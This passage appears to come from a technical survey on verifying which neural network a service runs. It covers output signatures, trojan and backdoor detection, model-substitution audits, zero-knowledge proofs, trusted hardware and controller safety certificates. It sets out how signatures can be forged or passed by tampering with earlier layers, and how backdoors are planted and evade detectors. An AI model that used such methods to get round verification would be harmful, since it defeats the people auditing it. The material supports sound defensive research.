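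Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described the ellipse in 2024 as something an attacker could extract. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed it as a signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* and tested it on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. They first moved each model's outputs into the subspaces of the other three, changing the probabilities of shared tokens as little as possible. This forged the linear signature, so only the ellipse could still distinguish the models. The model that generated the outputs was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

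The test also clearly distinguished the second-to-last training checkpoint of Olmo 2 from the final model. It needs only one generation step, whereas text watermarks need many. However, the published distances are averages, so they don't give an error rate for single outputs. The sample is also small, with four models and one neighbouring checkpoint, but there is good reason to expect the same result for other models because two ellipsoids in a space of thousands of dimensions have almost no points in common.

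### Access and the price of a forgery

To run the test, a verifier needs log-probabilities for at least d tokens from the same generation step, and services that report any give only a handful. Finlayson and colleagues therefore assume a service that also lets users add a bias b to the logits of chosen tokens. A large b pushes those tokens into the reported list, and comparing them with a reference token r that has no bias removes its effect:

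log p(i) = log p′(i) − b − log p′(r) + log p(r)

Here p′ is the probability with the bias and p is the probability without it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five log-probabilities per call, recovering a complete output takes 25,000 calls. Once the verifier knows the subspace, about 1,000 calls are enough for a hidden size of 4,096, because it can calculate the other values from the equations.

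When the ellipse paper appeared in 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds of this kind. It has since cut the number it returns. So an outsider can't run the test on most commercial models unless the provider cooperates.

A forger without the final-layer parameters has to work out the ellipsoid from the model's outputs, which costs much more. The equation of a general ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output fixes one of them. The four-token model has five, so five outputs reveal its ellipse. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 has about 8.4 million. Each output takes a number of queries proportional to d, and the forger needs longer prompts to get enough different outputs, so the total cost grows like d³ log d. At September 2025 prices, Finlayson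 and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,000 for OpenAI's smallest model, babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

The forger then has to fit an ellipsoid to the outputs, which takes time proportional to d⁶ with the best method. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64, and they timed the fitting step for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. By extrapolating, they estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. This is a very long extrapolation, since going from 256 to 8,192 dimensions multiplies the time by about a billion, and they advise readers to treat the estimate with caution.

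They chose "forgery-resistant" over "unforgeable" because they can't prove that fitting an unknown ellipse is the only way to produce a new point on it, though they know of no other. They also note that the complexity of the known attack is only polynomial in d, which is far from a cryptographic guarantee.

Anyone who has the final-layer parameters can forge an output without any fitting, by choosing a vector of length 1 and computing the output from it. In the four-token model, choosing c = 0.8 and s = 0.6 gives the valid output (1.6, 0.6, −1.6, −0.6) without a prompt or any other layers. Everyone has these parameters if the model is open. If it is closed, the provider has them, as does any inspector who holds them for checking. An outsider can also forge without fitting, by saving genuine outputs and arranging them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text the model never wrote.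 Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could look outputs up in a database of everything the provider has generated. It could also run a program that reconstructs prompts from log-probabilities, to see whether each output fits the text before it.

### A signature from rankings

The order of the tokens, from most to least likely, also carries a signature. Four tokens can come in 24 orders, but the model with logits (2c, s, −2c, −s) can produce only eight of them, ignoring ties. The third logit is minus the first and the fourth is minus the second, so if token 1 comes first, token 3 must come last. A real model can produce only an extremely small fraction of all orders.

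Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, tested 100 rankings from Pythia-70M. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not have produced any of them. If a service lets users ban tokens, the verifier can get a ranking without log-probabilities by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and then banning it. But the verifier may need a long list. Telling Olmo 3 8B apart from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking they tried and about half an hour of computing.

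The word "unforgeable" in the title has a narrow meaning. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix W that allows a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class that includes 3-SAT. This is a worst-case result, and nobody knows how hard typical cases are. The proof also covers only forging the parameters. A forger might be able to produce one convincing output without them, which the 2026 paper describes as an open question for both rankings and ellipses. For now, the ellipse's resistance to forgery depends on the large amount of resources the one known attack requires.

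### What a pass establishes

The ellipse test uses only the weights W, γ and β. If only the earlier layers change, the new outputs still lie on the same ellipse, because normalisation always rescales the vector x that those layers compute to length 1.

In the four-token model, let token 1 be "No" and token 3 be "Yes". For some prompt, the original layers produce c = 0.6 and s = 0.8, so the logits are (1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8) and the most likely answer is "No". After tampering, the layers produce c = −0.6 and s = 0.8. The logits become (−1.2, 0.8, 1.2, −0.8), which pass both tests just as the original logits do, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

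For the linear signature, researchers have confirmed this by experiment. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma with LoRA, a method that adds a small correction to chosen weight matrices. They then measured how far 300 outputs lay from the original subspace, on average:

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.00008 |
| Gemma, attention layers fine-tuned | 0.00007 to 0.00011 |
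| Gemma, final layer fine-tuned | 670,000 to 760,000 |
| Gemma 2, a successor | 550,000 |

Fine-tuning the attention layers left no trace. None of these papers reports the same experiment with the ellipse, so we can only infer that such a change would pass the ellipse test. The inference is fairly safe because it follows directly from the algebra. The only exception comes from ε, which makes the recovered length slightly less than 1. A change that made x extremely small would shorten that length noticeably, but few changes would do that by accident, and an attacker could easily avoid it.

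This also explains why the signatures can distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. Ordinary training updates every layer, including the final one, so the signature changes at every step, even when the model's behaviour barely changes. Someone can fine-tune a model without changing its signature by freezing the final layers. In the 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues use this to audit a service. If the outputs change but the subspace doesn't, they infer that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned part of the model.

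A failed test is just as easy to overinterpret. In Yang and Wu's table, the versions of Gemma with a fine-tuned final layer are further from the original than Gemma 2 is, so the distance doesn't measure how closely two models are related. To measure that, Yang and Wu count how many of the 300 outputs add a new direction outside the original subspace. The count was between 11 and 22 for the fine-tuned versions and 300 for Gemma 2. A low count can help an owner show that a model is a modified copy of their own, but not whether the modification made it better or worse.

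A pass is therefore evidence that an output came through particular final layers, but not that the behaviour is safe, because a model's harmful outputs lie on its ellipse too. The equations do prove a few claims that hold for every prompt. In the four-token model, the logit for "No" never exceeds 2, and its probability never exceeds about 78%. If we added a fifth token whose logit was always 0, it could never be the most likely, because at least one of the other four logits is always positive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a verifier can find such tokens in real models from the subspace alone.

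These patterns restrict only which outputs are possible, while most properties people care about concern which output goes with which input. "Yes" is a fine answer to some questions and a dangerous one to others, and an equation about outputs alone can't be used to distinguish these cases. A proof of good behaviour needs another source, such as a verifier with access to all the weights. A signature can't show that a service is running all of those weights, because it covers only the last few steps of the network. Zero-knowledge proofs and statistical identity tests are meant to cover the rest.

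### Loops among the neurons

Other researchers look for patterns inside the network that could show whether someone has tampered with it. They usually look for a trojan, or backdoor. To plant one, an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small white mark in the corner of an image, and mislabels them. The trained network behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

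Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, look for trojans with persistent homology, a method that describes the shape of data by its clusters and holes:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Give each pair of neurons a distance of 1 minus the correlation between their activations.
3. Raise a threshold from zero. Connect two neurons when the threshold reaches their distance, and fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are there.
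4. Note the threshold at which each loop appears and the one at which triangles have filled it in. Do the same for clusters, which merge as the threshold rises.

In a ring of four neurons, neighbours might have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite neurons none. If distance is 1 minus correlation, neighbours connect at a distance threshold of 0.5 and form a square, which is a loop. At a threshold of 1, opposite neurons also connect, and triangles fill the square, so the loop disappears. A persistence diagram plots the thresholds at which each loop and cluster appears and disappears.

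Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 trojaned networks that recognise handwritten digits. The longest-lasting loop tended to last longer in the trojaned networks, and it often contained a direct link between a neuron near the input and one near the output. The researchers interpret this link as a shortcut through which early neurons detect the trigger and late neurons switch the label.

That comparison used the attacker's own training data, which a verifier wouldn't have. They therefore built their detector using a few clean images per network, which they altered pixel by pixel to get more inputs. They then trained a classifier on 12 features of the diagrams, using networks they knew to be clean or trojaned. The last two rows below come from a public competition. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random trojaned network above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

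| Networks | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet5 | 85% | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet18 | 87% | 0.97 |
| Small photographs, ResNet18 | 93% | 0.97 |
| Small photographs, DenseNet121 | 84% | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 77% | 0.87 |
| Traffic signs, DenseNet | 62% | 0.69 |

These were good results for 2021. The detector clearly beat the methods Zheng and colleagues compared it with in every row but the last, where an older method did about as well.

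In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) had earlier used the same mathematics to detect individual images that an attacker had altered to fool a digit classifier. They built a graph of the signals that each image sends through the network, kept the strongest 1% of connections in each layer and compared the longest-lasting clusters with those typical of the predicted digit. Their detector reached 98% accuracy against an attack that was not designed to evade it.

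Both methods need far more access than the ellipse test, because the verifier has to read every neuron's activations, and Gebhart and Schrater's method also uses the weights. They also can't identify a network. Gebhart and Schrater acknowledge that completely different parts of a network can produce similar persistence diagrams. Any other four neurons with the same correlations would produce the same diagram as the ring of four neurons.

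Zheng and colleagues also prove two theorems, neither of which guarantees detection. One, a consistency theorem, shows that with enough independent inputs, the diagram the verifier measures is probably close to the one that unlimited data from the same distribution would give. The number of inputs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons and with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error. The theorem doesn't establish that a trojaned network has an unusual diagram. It also doesn't directly cover the practical detector, which uses altered copies of a few images rather than independent draws.

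The other theorem shows that a clean and a trojaned network can have very different diagrams, but only for one artificial data distribution and networks with two hidden layers of four neurons each. To guarantee detection, one would have to prove that every trojan of a given kind changes the diagram and that no clean network shows the same change. Neither theorem proves this, and the claim would probably be false if an attacker knew about the detector and trained the network to keep its diagram normal.

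### Later tests

Attackers have since defeated a related detector, TED, in this way. TED flags inputs whose position relative to their neighbours changes unusually from layer to layer. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a stronger version, describes attacks that keep malicious inputs close to legitimate ones across many layers, so that TED cannot tell them apart.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the prompts were poisoned with hidden instructions from an attacker. In Mistral 7B, a simple classifier separated clean from poisoned cases perfectly at all five layers in the published comparison. However, each case was a set of 4,096 activation vectors from different prompts, either all clean or all poisoned, so a verifier can't use this method on a single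 suspicious prompt. A standard linear classifier, working on one prompt at a time, was right 99.5% of the time at the first layer and 100% of the time from the eighth layer onward. Fay and colleagues present persistent homology mainly as a way to understand how attacks change a model's internal state, and their results support that use better than its use as a new detector.

The broadest evidence on finding trojans comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, and the other searches for an input that acts as a trigger. Persistent homology is not one of the two. A method that works for images often fails for text, and one weight-based method had an AUC of 0.98 on game-playing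 agents but only 0.67 on classifiers of PDF files. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which nobody planted. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this reliance much as they would a planted trigger. Even a detector that caught every planted trojan could therefore pass a network that an attacker can fool.

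## How can an outsider check which network is running?

A proof about one set of weights doesn't help a user whose requests go to a different set. Suppose an inspector proves that a network that always returns 0 stays below 0.5, and the provider then runs the spike network instead. The 1,001 queries from the first section wouldn't reveal the switch. For a language model, the ellipse signature wouldn't be enough to identify the network, because it covers only the final layers.

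Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call it model substitution when a provider advertises one model and answers with another. The replacement may be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned version, an unrelated model, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory and therefore gives slightly different outputs. Providers usually do this to save money, but they may also reroute requests when their servers are busy, and sometimes the change is unintentional. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

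A verifier starts from the hypothesis that the provider is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x) for every prompt x

where P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. A test looks for evidence against this. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the chance that it flags a real substitution. Because a test samples only some prompts, a pass can at best carry over a probabilistic guarantee. To carry over a universal claim, the verifier needs evidence that the weights are exactly the same.

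### Comparing samples of text

The simplest checks work poorly. A model asked for its name gives at best its family, such as "Gemma". Benchmark scores hardly change when a model is replaced with its 8-bit version. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on the exam-style test MMLU and 77.8% for its 8-bit version. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but these were only 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, about as accurate as guessing. Matching answers word for word against a local copy also fails. Even with random sampling turned off, the providers' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, because rounding depends on the machine.

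Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare distributions instead. Their test needs two sets of answers to the same prompts with the same sampling settings, one from the service and one from a trusted reference. The reference can be a local copy of an open model. It can also be the service itself at an earlier date, though then the test shows only whether something has changed. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

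MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues measure this by counting the positions where the two answers have the same token.

Suppose every answer is a single word, and the reference answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise, while the service answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.58, and one answer from each with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical. To judge whether an observed value could be due to chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recomputes the MMD each time.

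This kernel compares each position separately, so it misses some differences between models. For example, suppose one model answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and another does the same with "AB" and "BA". Their MMD is 0 even though they never give the same answer. Other kernels can detect every difference, but they need far more samples.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. For nearly all pairs of different models, it detected a swap every time. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama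 3.1, which it told apart about 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. A faulty sampling setting would also trigger the test, so the results don't show that anyone cheated, but the customers weren't getting the distribution they had probably assumed.

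A provider might notice ten copies of the same prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once:

1. Get one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the advertised model.
2. Score every answer. For each token, find its place in the local model's ranking of possible next tokens, then average the logarithms of these places.
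3. Record the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer. If 37 of the 100 do, the share is 0.37.
4. Repeat with 100 prompts. If the models are the same, the shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they do.

Step 2 uses the local model's logits, so the test works only for models with open weights. It can also miss changes that don't affect the distribution of scores.

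Zhu and colleagues gave both tests 100 queries and measured their power while they varied the share of answers from the replacement between 0 and 100%. These are the averages over that range:

| Replacement | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
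| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.80 |

The rank test can barely detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, since a test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05. It does better with fine-tuned models, detecting changes within the first pass over 500 training examples. It also beat the MMD test at detecting full replacement by another model.

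The rank test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. On one provider's Mistral endpoint, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial, while the rank test did so in 19% of trials. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's alarm rate fell to 21%.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

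A provider may send just a fraction of its requests to the cheaper model. Suppose this fraction is 10%, and a verifier's check flags an answer from the cheaper model with probability 0.2. Each query then leads to a flag with probability 0.02, and the chance of at least one flag in 100 queries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 87% chance of catching the diluted service in 100 queries assumes that the check never flags an honest answer. If it flags 1% of honest answers, an entirely honest provider gets at least one flag in 100 queries 63% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the verifier has to require at least four flags, which lowers the chance of catching the diluted service to about 33%. With 500 queries and a threshold of ten flags, that chance rises to about 91%.

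Tests that compare whole distributions lose more power, because dilution shrinks the difference they measure. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original model, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead counts suspicious answers. It runs the advertised model locally and scores how improbable each answer is under that model, measured in standard deviations from the value expected for the model's own text. Honest providers choose different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first fits one temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to centre the scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above zero. Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count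 so that each of the 16 to 19 legitimate configurations they simulated would exceed it at most 5% of the time. In one of their settings, exceeding the threshold meant having more than seven such answers out of 200.

The table gives the power for different shares of replaced answers and numbers of requests:

| Advertised model and replacement | 5%, 200 requests | 10%, 100 | 10%, 200 | 10%, 400 | 25%, 200 |
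|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short answers | 76% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, a 26B sibling, short answers | 29% | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, its predecessor, short answers | 9% | 19% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, its predecessor, long answers | 19% | 41% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| The same, with the predecessor hosted by its developer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

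An audit of 200 requests cost under 16 cents and took a few minutes on a GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank and MMD tests on the same legitimate configurations, both had zero power to detect 10% dilution in 200 requests. The last row of the table should be read with caution, though, because its replacement is the same model as in the row above and only the host differs.

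Every such test requires a decision about which differences count. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a stricter test. It detected 30% dilution with an average power of 85% when the two models were different enough, and could estimate the diluted share to within 4 percentage points if it already had a profile of the replacement. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their quantisation and software really did differ. Hidden instructions can also trigger a flag. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, Mei and colleagues' test flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose for a task instead of the text they write, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

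Mei and colleagues count some quantised versions of a network as legitimate. That is sensible for a customer who only wants a fair price, but wrong for someone who relies on a proof, because rounding the weights to 4 bits gives a different network. A property that an inspector proved for the 16-bit weights may not hold for the 4-bit ones.

Most of these tests need the model's weights, which rules out closed models. *KBF* (2026) avoids this when checking resellers by comparing the reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, the clean-sample bound from the third section would show only that the false-alarm rate is below 17%, even if the controls were a random sample. The comparison also can't help if the doubt is about the developer.

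### A mark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes auditing a service from these summaries alone. The method relies on a watermark that the provider must help insert into the summaries, not on a natural fingerprint.

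Before the service starts, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor also trains a small add-on that makes the model prefer these tokens when it writes summaries. The answers stay unmarked. Later the auditor counts how many of a summary's tokens belong to the advertised model's set and compares the count with that model's usual count. For this check, the auditor needs only the summary, the name of the model and the key.

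The experiments used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject of the prompts, and 87.4% for the hardest pair. When the substitute was an 8-bit copy of the same model, the test caught at least 91.6% of substitutions for three of the models, but between 3.6% and 44.5% for the smallest. Heavy rewriting of the summaries reduced detection, and in the worst case 63% of forged summaries passed.

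A pass is evidence only about the summary, because one model could write the answer while another writes the summary with a genuine watermark. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and write that linking the answer to the summary requires a further mechanism. For now, the method is better suited to a provider that wants to demonstrate good conduct than to one its customers distrust.

### Replaying the random choices

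Text tests are weak partly because a model can give many legitimate answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation. Serving software commonly picks a token by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the largest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. A verifier with the weights, sampling settings and seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have chosen.

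Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 2.3, 2.4 and 0.3, so the right choice is B. If the provider returned A, its total is 0.1 below B's, a gap that rounding could explain. If it returned C, the gap is 2.1, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on different machines.

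More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. The method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. It adds no overhead for the provider. The verifier has to run the model, but it can process a finished answer in one go, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Small deviations are harder to detect if the verifier must allow for several types of GPU. In one model, differences between two types of GPU nearly hid a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1.

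Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations. Two tokens are then enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But the record only shows that the right model produces these activations when given the text, not that it wrote the text, since anyone can feed it text from elsewhere and record the activations.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

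Both versions require a verifier who has the weights. A provider that keeps them secret can publish a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that would change if any of them did. A common construction is the Merkle tree. The provider hashes each weight, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, which serves as the commitment. It can later reveal one weight and prove that it belongs to the commitment by supplying the hashes along its branch, about 33 for a model with seven billion weights.

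An inspector who has proved a property of the weights can publish the same commitment string, so everybody knows which network the proof is about. The commitment alone doesn't show that the provider uses those weights to answer users. To show that, the provider must prove that it used them to compute each answer.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from running the committed weights on a given input, without revealing the weights. The method translates every step of the calculation into equations, and the provider proves that it has values that satisfy all of them. The customer has to trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof and whoever vouches for the commitment, but not the provider.

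In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual computing overhead of cryptographic proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more. When they ran zkLLM, a leading system from 2024, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, one proof took 388 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version. That estimate is probably too high, because it multiplies the proving time for one pass by 2,000, and one pass can cover all the tokens of a finished answer.

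Researchers have since reduced the computation required in several ways. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, calculates that a single proof for the smallest GPT-2 would need more than a billion equations. Wang therefore proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to guarantee that the output of one layer is the input of the next. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proofs of training, but it indicates current speeds. For 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covers takes about 131 seconds, and committing to the weights takes roughly half an hour. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026), designed for commercial services, checks only a sample of the large matrix multiplications and skips any parts of the model that the request did not use.

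These systems deal with rounding by using whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. Someone first has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic and replace functions such as softmax with approximations (Wang uses 16-bit lookup tables). The converted model gives the same result on every machine, so the verifier needs no error tolerance. But it is a slightly different function from the original, so anyone who wants to combine such a proof with formal verification should formally verify the converted model.

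### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues published a much cheaper scheme in March 2026, which gives up the proof of every step:

1. The provider answers the query and commits to every activation that the network computed along the way.
2. The verifier sends a random number, which determines a path from one output unit back to the input, with one unit in each layer.
3. For each unit on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights in between.
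4. The verifier recalculates each unit from its inputs and accepts if every result agrees.

The provider can't adjust the activations in step 3, because it committed to them before it learned the path. On Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the costs compare as follows:

| | zkLLM | One random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 388 s | about 6 ms |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |
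| Verifier's time | 2.4 s | 12 ms |

The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is much weaker. The check catches a provider that runs a substantially different model and submits that model's real activations. Even this guarantee rests on experiments. The researchers compared Llama 2 with its chat version, whose weights are very similar, and recalculated the units of one with activations from the other. The average discrepancy grew from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. The tolerance has to be larger than ordinary rounding errors but small enough for the verifier to detect such gaps. A lightly quantised copy, whose outputs barely differ, may fall outside the guarantee.

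A provider could also commit to activations that no model produced. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge a convincing record for Llama 2 and failed every time, but better attempts might succeed. Each path visits only one unit per layer, so it would take about 12,000 paths to visit a particular unit in a layer of 4,096 with 95% probability. Protection against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models. Every check also reveals some weights and activations, which a provider with a secret model may not accept.

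If two competing providers run the same computation and at least one is honest, a customer can find out which is honest. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol that narrows the providers' disagreement to a single step, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

A verifier can check a random sample of answers instead of requiring a proof of each one. Suppose a provider must commit to each answer before it learns whether the verifier will check it, and the verifier checks 1% at random with a method that never misses a substitution. If 10% of the answers come from another model, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. About 3,000 requests then give a 95% chance of catching it, and a busy service handles that many very quickly. At zkLLM's 388 seconds per proof, the average proving time would be about 4 seconds per answer, which is still a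 lot but no longer unreasonable. If the penalty for getting caught is high, a lower rate of checks may be enough to deter cheating.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. A customer compares the hash with the published one. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs support this.

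The signature shows which program and weights a genuine chip has loaded. It gives no evidence about the individual arithmetic steps, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The serving software should also be open, because a program's hash is of little use if nobody can inspect the program. The customer's encrypted connection must end inside the protected area. Rounding isn't a problem, because nobody has to reproduce the outputs.

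Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100. With one request at a time, speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second (15%). With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service runs, it fell from 971 to 943 (3%). The wait for the first token grew by 9% and 16%, respectively.

The 3% overhead is no longer the main obstacle. The provider needs the right hardware and must be willing to offer the signatures, and someone has to publish hashes of the approved weights. For a customer who has a proof about particular weights and trusts the chip's maker, these signatures are currently the most practical way to connect that proof to a running service.

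## What can be proved when the controlled system's state or dynamics are hidden?

A network that controls a machine affects its own future inputs. A steering command changes a car's position, the new position leads to another command, and the car may leave the road hundreds of steps later. A verifier who knows exactly which weights are running and what they output for every input still can't conclude that the car is safe. The verifier must also know how the car responds to each command and, usually, something about where it is now.

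A verifier with the weights and a system model can calculate the reachable set one step at a time. This covers only a fixed number of steps, and the bounds tend to loosen at each step. To prove safety for all time, verifiers usually look for a set of states that the system can't leave.

### Inductive invariants and barrier certificates

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the example of a counter that starts at 0, adds 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 3. An inductive invariant is a set of states that meets three conditions:

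1. It contains every initial state.
2. If it contains a state, it also contains every state that can come next.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

The first two conditions ensure that the system never leaves the set. If values above 3 are unsafe, the set from 0 to 3 meets all three conditions, so the counter is safe forever. "Every number except 7" is not an inductive invariant, even though the counter never reaches 7, because the set contains 6 and the next number is 7. The second condition covers a single step from every number in the set, including 6, whether or not the system can reach that number. Checking a single step is much easier than checking an endless run, but somebody has to find a suitable set.

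With a neural controller, the second condition involves both the network and the physics. General-purpose solvers don't work well on the network, and network verifiers can't handle most physical models. Zhou and Tripakis therefore handle the network and the physics separately. They split the candidate set into boxes and use bound propagation to compute a range that contains the network's outputs for each box. A solver then checks whether any output in that range could move the system out of the candidate set. If the answer is unclear, they split the box further.

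They tested this on a simulated object that a network steers through a rectangular region. The method settled every case in under six seconds, with networks of up to two layers of 1,024 units. A single solver given the whole problem took more than an hour for every network with layers of 64 units or more. For one network, the candidate set was not inductive. The controller may still be safe, because the object may never reach the states from which it would leave the set, and the set was slightly smaller than the safe region.

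A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B of the system state. Oumer, Alanwar and Zamani (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes*, give these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(next state) ≤ B(x) for every x that is not unsafe, whatever the permitted inputs and disturbances are.

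A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that starts at or below 0, never rises as the system runs, and is positive in every unsafe state. The system therefore can't reach an unsafe state, and the states with B ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. For example, suppose a variable x halves at each step, starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and is unsafe above 1. Then B(x) = x² − 0.25 is a barrier certificate, because it is at most 0 at the start, is more than 0.75 in the unsafe region, and never increases when x halves.

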